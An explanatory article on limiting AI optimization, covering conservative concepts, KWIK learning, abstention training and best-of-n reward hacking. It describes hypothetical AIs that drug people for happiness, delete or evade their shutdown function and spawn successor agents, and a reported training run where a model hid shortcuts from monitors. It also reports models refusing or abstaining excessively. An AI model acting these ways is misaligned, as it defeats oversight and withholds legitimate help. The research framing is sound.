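# Limiting optimization instead of adding prohibitions: conservative concepts, satisficing and quantilizers

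## Why does forbidding bad outcomes one at a time fail?

Limiting optimization is an approach in AI safety to systems whose stated goals are imperfect. Most goals that people can write down, or teach a machine to recognize, only partly match what they want, and a system that pursues such a goal hard enough tends to produce outcomes that meet the goal but that people don't want. Conservative concepts, satisficing and quantilizers are three proposals motivated by the suspicion that adding a prohibition each time this happens will not work. They limit how hard the system pursues its goal, or which options it may consider.

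A few terms recur throughout. The *proxy objective* is the stated goal or score that the AI pursues. *Hidden loss* is the harm that the proxy objective leaves out, so that

true value = proxy score − hidden loss.

A *maximizer* is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected proxy score. If hidden loss is about the same for every option, a maximizer does well, because proxy score and true value rank the options in roughly the same order. It can do badly when the options with the highest scores also have the largest hidden losses. For example, a cleaning robot scored only on speed will knock over a vase that stands on its fastest route.

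For developers of language models, the proxy objective is usually a *reward model*, which is trained to score a response by predicting, for instance, how much a user would like it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) attributes errors in these scores to scarce human-labeled data and the difficulty of turning an aim such as helpfulness into a metric. The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from a language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model does not change, and the reward model serves only as what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a "reranker".

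A larger n applies more optimization pressure. At n = 1 the reward model has no influence. If we express each score as a percentile of the language model's ordinary output, the winner's expected percentile is n/(n + 1), which is the 50th for one draw, the 90th for nine and the 99th for ninety-nine. As n grows, the procedure approaches a maximizer over everything the language model could write.

Raising n in best-of-n sampling always raises the expected proxy score, but it can lower the expected true reward. The top-scoring output is selected partly for its quality and partly because of the reward model's error, and a larger n makes it more likely that the selected output has a large error. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, expected true reward either moves in one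 direction as n rises or changes direction exactly once. Researchers call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a common trend in best-of-n sampling. The same flawed score can therefore be useful at a small n and harmful at a large one. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the outcome from whether right or wrong answers predominate at the far upper end of the score distribution, where the selected outputs come from when n is large.

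### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the designers don't change how strongly the system optimizes, and instead forbid bad results as they appear. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives the standard illustration of what happens next.

Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined in terms of people's brain states. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power. The AI now understands the world better and has more policies open to it, including giving people heroin, which it begins to plan. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin to humans.

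After the next gain in intelligence, the AI plans to administer cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI starts researching a new drug that isn't listed. They manage to define a category that covers the AI forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to build an external machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, the AI plans to pay humans. They then penalize all involuntary drugging for happiness, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI prepares an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage. All seems well until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will. It then finds the option of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

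None of the bans changed the ranking of the remaining options. In an invented example, errands score 10, heroin 90, cocaine 89 and an unlisted drug 88. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10 but leaves cocaine at 89, far above errands. Heroin scores well because it acts directly on the brain's pleasure system, and similar drugs score well for the same reason, so the next-best option is likely to resemble the one the programmers have just removed. Among the options a prohibition doesn't cover, the one most like the forbidden option is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

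Suppose that on round i the AI has a utility function Uᵢ, and people object to its best attainable option, Xᵢ. They add a penalty Pᵢ to make a new function Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The new optimum looks acceptable until the AI's range of options widens. Then the optimum shifts to Xᵢ₊₁, which is very close to Xᵢ and differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ. The delay is misleading, because a programmer who checks the AI's behavior during it will find that the patch worked.

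This pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching, by planning or some other process, and whatever led the search to the blocked option must also favor similar options. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list those similar options. A designer who forbids the center square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that resembles heroin. The AI must also lack an exact specification of what counts as good. Chess is rich too, but a chess program has a complete definition of a won position, so its programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning. People sometimes meet all three conditions. When a law bans a profitable practice, people often replace it with a close variant that is technically legal.

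In the discussion below the entry, a commenter named Paul accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much. He thinks designs of the form "maximize X, minus an ad hoc penalty" are so plainly doomed that reasonable researchers will work on something else. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space, even if their designers set out to build another kind of agent. The two sides disagree about the architecture of future AI, but neither expects a list of penalties to contain a capable maximizer.

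### Patch resistance

Alignment researchers call problems like this *patch-resistant*, meaning that they expect most simple fixes to fail and the difficulty to reappear elsewhere. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two common causes.

One reason is that certain intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Say a programmer writes a shutdown function into an AI that can modify itself. The AI deletes the function because it can achieve more while running. The programmer subtracts a million points for deleting or obstructing the function, so the AI writes another function that reboots it after shutdown. The programmer then adds a penalty for operating after shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. Each patch blocks one way of continuing the work, but the AI still has a reason to find another because continuing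 helps it achieve its goal.

The other cause is the complexity of what people value. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between molecules that are safe to eat and those that aren't is very irregular, and the word hides that irregularity. "Make people happy, but not in some weird worthless way" seems like a short instruction for the same reason. A programmer might try to convey it through simple substitutes, first smiles, then pleasure, then pleasure without artificial drugs, but maximizing each one leads to a strange outcome. A few examples labeled "not what we meant" are unlikely to identify all the ways an outcome can go wrong.

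A patch-resistant problem can still be solvable. Early AI researchers who worked in first-order logic struggled to represent that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. They kept adding special cases in increasingly complicated "nonmonotonic logics". Bayesian networks later handled such inferences compactly because they represent causes and their probabilities directly. The special cases had been needed because the representation was wrong, so adding more would not have helped. Arbital uses this example to warn that in alignment, whatever engineers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

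### Eurisko and the rule changes

Thought experiments about heroin don't show whether real systems behave this way. An early case is a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, described in *EURISKO*. The program learns new heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. Lenat used it to design fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction naval wargame in which players spend a fixed budget on warships. According to the writer Eric Drexler, whose account is reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, the other contestants at the 1981 national tournament laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. It won every round, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

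One of Eurisko's exploits concerned fuel tenders. The rules required each player to keep a minimum share of the fleet's tonnage away from the fighting as tenders. A heuristic led Eurisko to use warships as tenders, and whenever front-line ships took moderate damage, they traded places with the fresh ones in the rear. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate. In response, the tournament directors slowed the swap from 1982 onward. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

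Human players were also looking for loopholes in these rules. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted fifteen groups of changes after the first season. Designers had been buying single batteries of many weapons only to benefit from a rule about how damage accumulates. Others tried to get around the limit on pilots by using robots, so the draft made the ban on robots more specific. Eurisko's record is partly Lenat's work, since he worked with the program and helped pick out its ideas. The case still meets the conditions well: a search over a rich space of designs, a score based on winning, and referees who could close only the loopholes they had seen.

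### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Language models now produce written reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The estimate comes from an existing training run and concerns the model's use of shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high grade without doing the task as intended.

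During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

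The pattern fits a nearest unblocked strategy. If training penalizes a shortcut that the model writes about, the model can avoid the penalty and keep its grade by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. The model need not have planned this, because training strengthens whatever scores well. The evidence is limited because the run was small and not part of any production model, and shortcuts were measured partly through features that merely accompany them. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors, so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting misalignment.

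### Could an AI learn the point of the patches?

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an AI treat each added prohibition as evidence of a broader rule. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one, so they keep adding rules for other colors. A better robot would infer from these rules that it should not break vases at all. Similarly, a child whose grandfather shouts about one broken vase does not conclude that breaking the others is allowed. Some generalization is unavoidable anyway, because even the rule about white vases has to apply in every room and in any light.

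Learning from patches could replace prohibitions only if the patches were varied enough for the AI to infer restrictions far from any of them. Armstrong's test is whether an AI could infer "don't imprison small children" from a set of household rules. The AI would also have to learn the intended lesson rather than another that fits the same patches. "Avoid whatever people object to" and "avoid whatever people notice" agree on every case that led to a patch, since people had noticed each one. An AI that learned the second could still manipulate the people who write the patches. In Google's run, training pressure on the reasoning was associated with a larger share of silent shortcuts.

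Recent experiments suggest that models do generalize widely from narrow training, but not always as far or in the direction that their trainers want. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in 2025 and found that it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence to users who wanted money. This gave some safety researchers hope that a few good examples might spread just as far. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that when they trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find, its cheating spread to other graded tasks but not to its conduct elsewhere. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, though it could stop refusing when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was in plain view. To rely on models learning from patches,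 trainers would need a way to control how far each lesson spreads, and neither experiment provides one.

The three alternatives do not require anyone to foresee each bad outcome. A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible, so an unfamiliar case counts as forbidden until someone approves it. A satisficer accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold, without having to find the highest. A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, such as those a human would probably take.

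## Can an AI learn a concept narrow enough to exclude dangers nobody listed?

A conservative concept has to be both simple and narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* with a guessing game about numbers. One player has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The other player has to work out the category. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

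| Rule | Numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| Only the approved numbers | 3, 5, 13, 19 |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will settle on "all odd numbers", which admits 9^999, a number far larger than any approved example. The bare list is too narrow, because it never admits a new number. It isn't simple either, since every further example makes it longer. The two rules in between are both fairly simple and fairly narrow, so both count as conservative concepts. "Primes from 3 to 19" is the narrower one, but it needs the more complicated idea of a prime to exclude just two more numbers, 9 and 15.

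One way to express this trade-off is to give each rule that fits the examples a cost,

cost = complexity + λ × size,

where size measures how many possible cases the rule admits and λ sets how much narrowness matters. With λ at zero, "all odd numbers" has the lowest cost. With a very large λ, the bare list does. A useful concept needs a value in between. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from MIRI, leave open what a reasonable compromise would be, and even whether conservative concepts form a natural category.

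An overly broad rule does more damage in an AI that makes things than in one that only sorts them. A sorting program may never encounter 9^999, but an AI that has to produce an instance can choose anything the rule admits, and will usually choose by some further criterion, such as cost. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and now has to make screwdrivers. If tiny ones are cheaper and its concept doesn't restrict size, it will make tiny ones. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. A perfectly minimal concept would be useless, because the AI might refuse to make any screwdriver if it could not copy one of the 10,000 exactly.

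### The burrito problem

Suppose an AI has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its programmers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might be that a burrito looks a certain way and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. A burrito laced with botulinum toxin satisfies that rule.

The programmers could add a burrito with botulinum to the negative examples. The simplest rule that fits the data then gains one condition, "no botulinum", so a burrito with ricin still passes. If the programmers add that one too, a burrito with radioactive iodine-131 still passes. Each negative example removes one danger, just as each penalty in the heroin story removed one drug, so the programmers have to think of every poison before the AI uses it.

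None of the five approved burritos contains poison, so a narrow rule, which admits as little as possible beyond them, will keep to ingredients like theirs. It can exclude botulinum, ricin and iodine-131 even if the AI has no concept of poison. The programmers' main job is then to find positive examples with nothing wrong with them. That is easier than imagining every poison they might have left out, because they can inspect the burritos they have. But if all five came from a kitchen with lead in its water, the rule would admit lead.

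The rule must also allow a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five. Theorists of language generation study a similar task, in which a program sees valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a generator can trivially cover every valid string by allowing all strings, or make few errors by repeating its training examples. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) recounts Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's proof that a program can, in general, generate valid new strings even though it can't, in general, identify the language. By analogy, an AI could make a good sixth burrito without knowing exactly where the category ends. However, their guarantee holds only in the limit, after the program has seen enough examples, and mistakes before then could be fatal if the product is food.

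### Drawing the boundary around causes

A poisonous burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so a narrow concept of burrito *images* would include the poisonous one. Arbital proposes applying the narrow concept to whatever the AI believes caused the images, in this case the burrito itself.

Taylor and colleagues describe what can go wrong otherwise. An AI is supposed to put food in a room, and it learns this task from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. It could print a picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. All the training signals would then indicate success. More sensors would make the trick harder, but the AI would still be pursuing sensor readings.

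They sketch a possible solution. People first put a real sandwich in the room, and the AI records the resulting state of the world, G, according to its own model. It then learns a compact description φ of any state S and scores the state by its distance from the real sandwich:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

The method works only if φ describes the sandwich and the picture differently. The two look the same now, but moving the camera would show that the picture is flat. So if the AI has to choose a φ that helps it predict future observations, the two descriptions will probably differ.

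A harder case is an AI that unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulation of a room with a sandwich, because then every future observation matches too. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it could still look around and find no sandwich, so φ is far from φ(G) at that moment, and a slowly changing φ could not reach φ(G) at once. They offer this only as a direction for research.

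### Conservative planning

An AI can also reach an acceptable result by a dangerous route. *Conservative planning* means reaching a goal by steps that resemble steps already seen and approved. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI in a video game watches human players run around, then has to design an agent that moves a box across a room. The AI could make the agent fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground.

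One very early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. If the AI learned the simplest concept of a smile, it might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, because their small size would let it make more of them. A conservative concept might include only smiles on actual humans who are experiencing pleasure. A conservative planner would also have to produce those smiles by existing methods, so it couldn't invent new drugs but could still use heroin. Arbital accepts that the heroin outcome is bad and argues only that it is closer than the tiny smiley faces to what people meant.

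Conservative planning can also back up other safeguards. Suppose an AI is instructed to limit its side effects, but its measure of them has a loophole that permits turning all available matter into pink cars. "Disassemble stars for more paint" resembles no approved step, so a conservative planner would not take it automatically.

An unusual step is sometimes better, as when synthesizing the burrito with a nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. Arbital suggests that the AI could then flag the step to a human before acting. This keeps more options open than avoiding unusual steps altogether, but it relies on people understanding what they approve.

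It also relies on the AI not asking all the time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes how often an agent would need to consult a mentor. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, so one disastrous round can bring the whole product close to zero. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, both the rate of questions and the shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero over time.

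*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. The agent mostly follows a default algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, so the designers still need a measure of similarity that puts a poisoned burrito far from a safe one.

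### Penalizing false acceptances

Machine learning already has ways to make a classifier cautious. In a discussion below the Arbital entry, one commenter proposed training a classifier to minimize

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity,

where a false positive is a case that the classifier wrongly accepts and a false negative is one that it wrongly rejects. Here λ sets the weight of simplicity, and wrongly accepting a case costs 100 times as much as wrongly rejecting one.

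In reply to a similar suggestion, Yudkowsky said that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the hard part is training data that is ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. If the data contains no burrito with ricin, a rule that admits ricin makes no false positives on that data, so the formula's factor of 100 adds no penalty. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) formally defines the cautious goal as almost no false positives and as few false negatives as possible. But it also measures errors relative to the distribution that the examples come from, and an AI that invents new burritos can leave that distribution.

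Choosing the smallest rule that fits the examples gives a stronger guarantee. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) calls this a "conservative classifier". The learner starts with a fixed class of candidate rules and picks the *least* one consistent with the examples, meaning that every other consistent rule also accepts everything it accepts. If the true rule is in the class, the learner therefore accepts nothing that the true rule rejects, even among kinds of input it has never seen. For example, if the class consists of ranges of cooking temperature and the approved burritos were cooked at 70 to 85 degrees, the learner accepts only burritos cooked in that range.

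A least rule doesn't always exist. Suppose there are three dishes and each candidate rule rejects exactly one. Once the learner hears that the first dish is good, two candidates remain, "first and second" and "first and third". Neither lies inside the other, so the learner has no safe choice between them. By a known theorem that Sharma and Sun build on, learning without false positives is possible exactly when the class always contains a least rule and has finite VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns its rules can fit.

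The choice of class also determines how far the learner generalizes, a role otherwise played by a preference for simple rules. If the class in the number game includes every possible list of numbers, the narrowest rule that fits the examples allows only 3, 5, 13 and 19. If it includes only ranges of odd numbers, the narrowest rule is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". Someone has to choose a class that is small enough for the learner to generalize but still contains the correct rule, and nobody knows how to write down such a class for a concept like safe food.

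### Recognizing what is unfamiliar

*One-class classification* learns from approved examples alone and rejects whatever looks too different from them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, applied it to prompts for language models. Their system, T3, uses three text-embedding models to turn each prompt into vectors and measures where these lie relative to the vectors of safe prompts. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the measurements typical of safe prompts. T3 trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones.

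T3 did very well on toxic language. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in a dataset called OffensEval, it wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for the best of the other systems. Style may explain part of this success, because the safe test prompts came from the same collections of instructions to AI assistants as the training data, whereas OffensEval consists of tweets. A harmful request that looks typical falls inside T3's boundary. On XSTest, where harmful requests use short, ordinary sentences, T3 had to flag 87.6% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones, and several rival systems did better.

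Harmless requests can be unusual too. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), whose method also scores how typical an input is of safe behavior, warns that such detectors raise false alarms when legitimate use differs from the training examples. Operators may then loosen the threshold and miss more harmful inputs. The paper recommends these detectors as a complement to classifiers trained on known harms.

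### Learners that can say "I don't know"

A learner can also leave ambiguous cases to a person. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. A better learner would identify both "tank type" and "brightness" as concepts that fit the data, and would refer the first American tank in sunshine to a person.

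*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this into a formal framework called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. The number of times the learner may say "I don't know" is also limited. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it does not depend on new cases resembling old ones. This suits an AI whose actions affect what it meets next.

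The simplest KWIK algorithm for a finite set of hypotheses keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and makes a prediction only when all of them agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and discards the wrong hypotheses. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so the owner says it at most 89 times before being able to predict every fight. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group of customers might have to say it 1,024 times.

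Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could be the set of *unambiguously* positive cases. In the number game, suppose the hypotheses not yet ruled out are "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". The number 7 fits all three, so the concept includes it. The numbers 9 and 21 each fit only some of them, so the AI leaves them out or asks about them.

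This guarantee also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. If none of the surviving hypotheses rules out ricin, the learner will accept it without asking. The number of questions can also be prohibitive. When the rule is a conjunction of yes-or-no conditions on n variables, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. When Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for hypothesis classes much simpler than neural networks.

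### Training language models to hold back

Language models don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, but developers can train them to decline when an answer would be unreliable. Standard reinforcement learning discourages this, because if only success earns a reward, a wild guess is never worse than admitting ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

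Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the reward. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", earns a value c in between. To maximize its average reward, a model should attempt a problem only if its chance of success is above c. In practice, standard training methods could collapse into a model that always declined. Once a model almost never attempts a problem, it has almost no successes to learn from, and the training signal fades. The authors therefore maximized a different quantity,

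(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

which falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the pressure to succeed remains.

They trained a small model with several values of c, each paired with an instruction about how careful to be. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model made errors 8.9% of the time under the most cautious instruction, compared with 79.1% when it had to attempt every problem. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower under the cautious instruction. The training covered only mathematics, but the cautious instructions also improved abstention on subjects such as history and medicine. In a version of Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

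Tests of leading models suggest that a model can abstain often without recognizing what it doesn't know. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%. The models should have abstained when the correct answer was replaced with a wrong one, but this change raised the rates by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the differences between the models therefore reflect general caution. This kind of caution makes a model less useful. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite imagery, GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of its attempts at recognition questions that needed a map, although it was right in 98.0% of those it answered.

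A more accurate model can also rank lower if it is less restrained about guessing. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct, but ranks Gemini 4 Carbon higher overall.

Agents have to decide when not to act as well as when not to answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks to measure whether they acted and held back when they should. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no better at holding back when an action would change something than when they were only looking up information. An agent that planned conservatively would take more care with changes, because it could not undo some of them.

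A model may already contain some of the information it needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a simple linear probe can detect from a model's internal activity whether a question is answerable. It uses such a probe to decide when the model should ask for clarification of an underspecified request. This worked nearly as well as using the true labels. However, the probe detects missing information, and a request for a burrito can be clear even when the recipe is unsafe.

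### Does conservatism need special work?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that conservative concepts needed their own research program. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano (2016) proposed that the AI could instead consider many possible meanings of "burrito", with a probability for each, and make the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing.

Yudkowsky answered that this might still lead to extremes. Suppose the approved burritos are fresh and the rejected ones are stale. The AI might then make something far fresher than any real burrito. The hypothesis that a burrito can be *too* fresh would prevent this, but only if the AI thought of it. Or the AI might model the people who label burritos and make a strange object whose appearance leaves them absolutely certain it should be approved. Yudkowsky granted that with enough hypotheses the proposal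 might be a form of conservatism, but suspected that building in narrowness directly could be easier.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that the idea is either hopeless or unnecessary. He saw no hope for it if designers are relying on the AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intend. If they instead have a process that can determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, they could reward the AI based on the results of that process. An AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it without being told to, because making definite burritos earns a high reward.

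Yudkowsky disagreed with both parts of Christiano's argument. He thought generalizing narrowly from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would need to account for every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the AI could not take control of the judge, and that the judge would detect poisons its builders didn't know about.

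Christiano focused on how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos, the designers can provide one. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the AI's resources on each check and still increase the total resources used by only half. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build. He thought the modest requirement was more likely but wasn't sure, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

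The experiments by Arora and colleagues partly support each of them. In mathematics, a program can check an answer against a known solution, and the model cannot influence the result. With this kind of check, the model learned when to decline even though nobody had marked which problems were too hard for it, as Christiano's argument predicts. But standard reward training sometimes produced a model that always declined, so the researchers had to design a new objective to get useful caution. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new kind of food is safe to eat.

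## Does a narrow concept hold when the agent searches for its edge?

A narrow concept leaves an AI with fewer dangerous options, but it doesn't change how the AI chooses among those that remain. A maximizer told to stay inside a conservative boundary will take the permitted case that scores highest, which will often lie at the edge. According to Arbital, a simple, narrow concept might still include some dangerous instances, and strong enough optimization could find them. The boundary therefore has to be free of loopholes, a requirement that lists of prohibitions could not meet.

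In an invented example, a rule sets a range for each of 20 ingredients based on five approved burritos, and an AI must make the cheapest burrito the rule permits. It will use the minimum of every expensive ingredient and the maximum of every cheap one. Each of these amounts appears in some approved burrito, but no approved burrito combines them all. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to set every ingredient to one end of its range, and five burritos provide little evidence about any of them. If two cheap preservatives are harmless separately but toxic together, the cheapest burrito may contain the maximum of both. A program that picked a permitted burrito at random would rarely pick that one.

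Arbital suggests a stricter definition of conservatism that would also exclude a case if it is the only permitted one with some special property that the search favors. The cheapest permitted burrito would then count as unusual because it is the cheapest. But everything an AI plans has at least one special property, which is that the AI planned it, so a strict version of this rule might exclude every plan.

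### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n sampling allows a small test of the worry, because a larger n means a harder search. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026), Zhuohao Yu, Steven Wu and Adam Block replaced the fixed boundary with a penalty that grows as an answer becomes less familiar:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

The prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. A reward model is a neural network that turns an answer into successive layers of numbers before it produces a score. The researchers trained another network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers at the tenth layer from the same answer. They trained it only on a language model's answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The predictor becomes accurate on answers of that kind but tends to make larger errors on other kinds, because training never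 corrected its errors on them. Earlier researchers had used such errors as a bonus to encourage learning agents to explore.

Nobody has to list the ways a bad answer can get a high score from the reward model, or even label answers as right or wrong. But the predictor learns which answers are typical, not which are good, and some typical answers are wrong.

The language model was Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and n ranged from 1 to 512. Besides GSM8K, the tests included harder mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard). The predictor had seen no answers from either. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

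| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that accuracy fell almost to zero at n = 512, and the penalty prevented only part of the fall. On both harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

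Some of the gain may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked the model to put its final number after a particular marker. Yu, Wu and Block describe one case in which the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct answer that followed the instructions rose from 976th to first. They note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, but not always in the required format, so a preference for familiar answers at least filters out the badly formatted ones. This is useful, but much less demanding than recognizing a novel danger.

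They also proved that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where the reward model agrees with the true reward about familiar features of an answer but can be wrong about the rest. Plain best-of-n then achieves a fixed share of the best true reward available among the n answers,

share = 1/√(1 + a²),

where a is the standard deviation of the reward model's error divided by that of the true reward. If the two are equal, the share is about 71%. With a suitable penalty, it approaches 100% as n grows. However, the proof assumes that only familiar features affect the true reward, so avoiding unfamiliar ones never means giving up a better answer. And in this setting plain best-of-n keeps improving with n, just by less than it could, so the theorem doesn't model the decline seen in the experiment.

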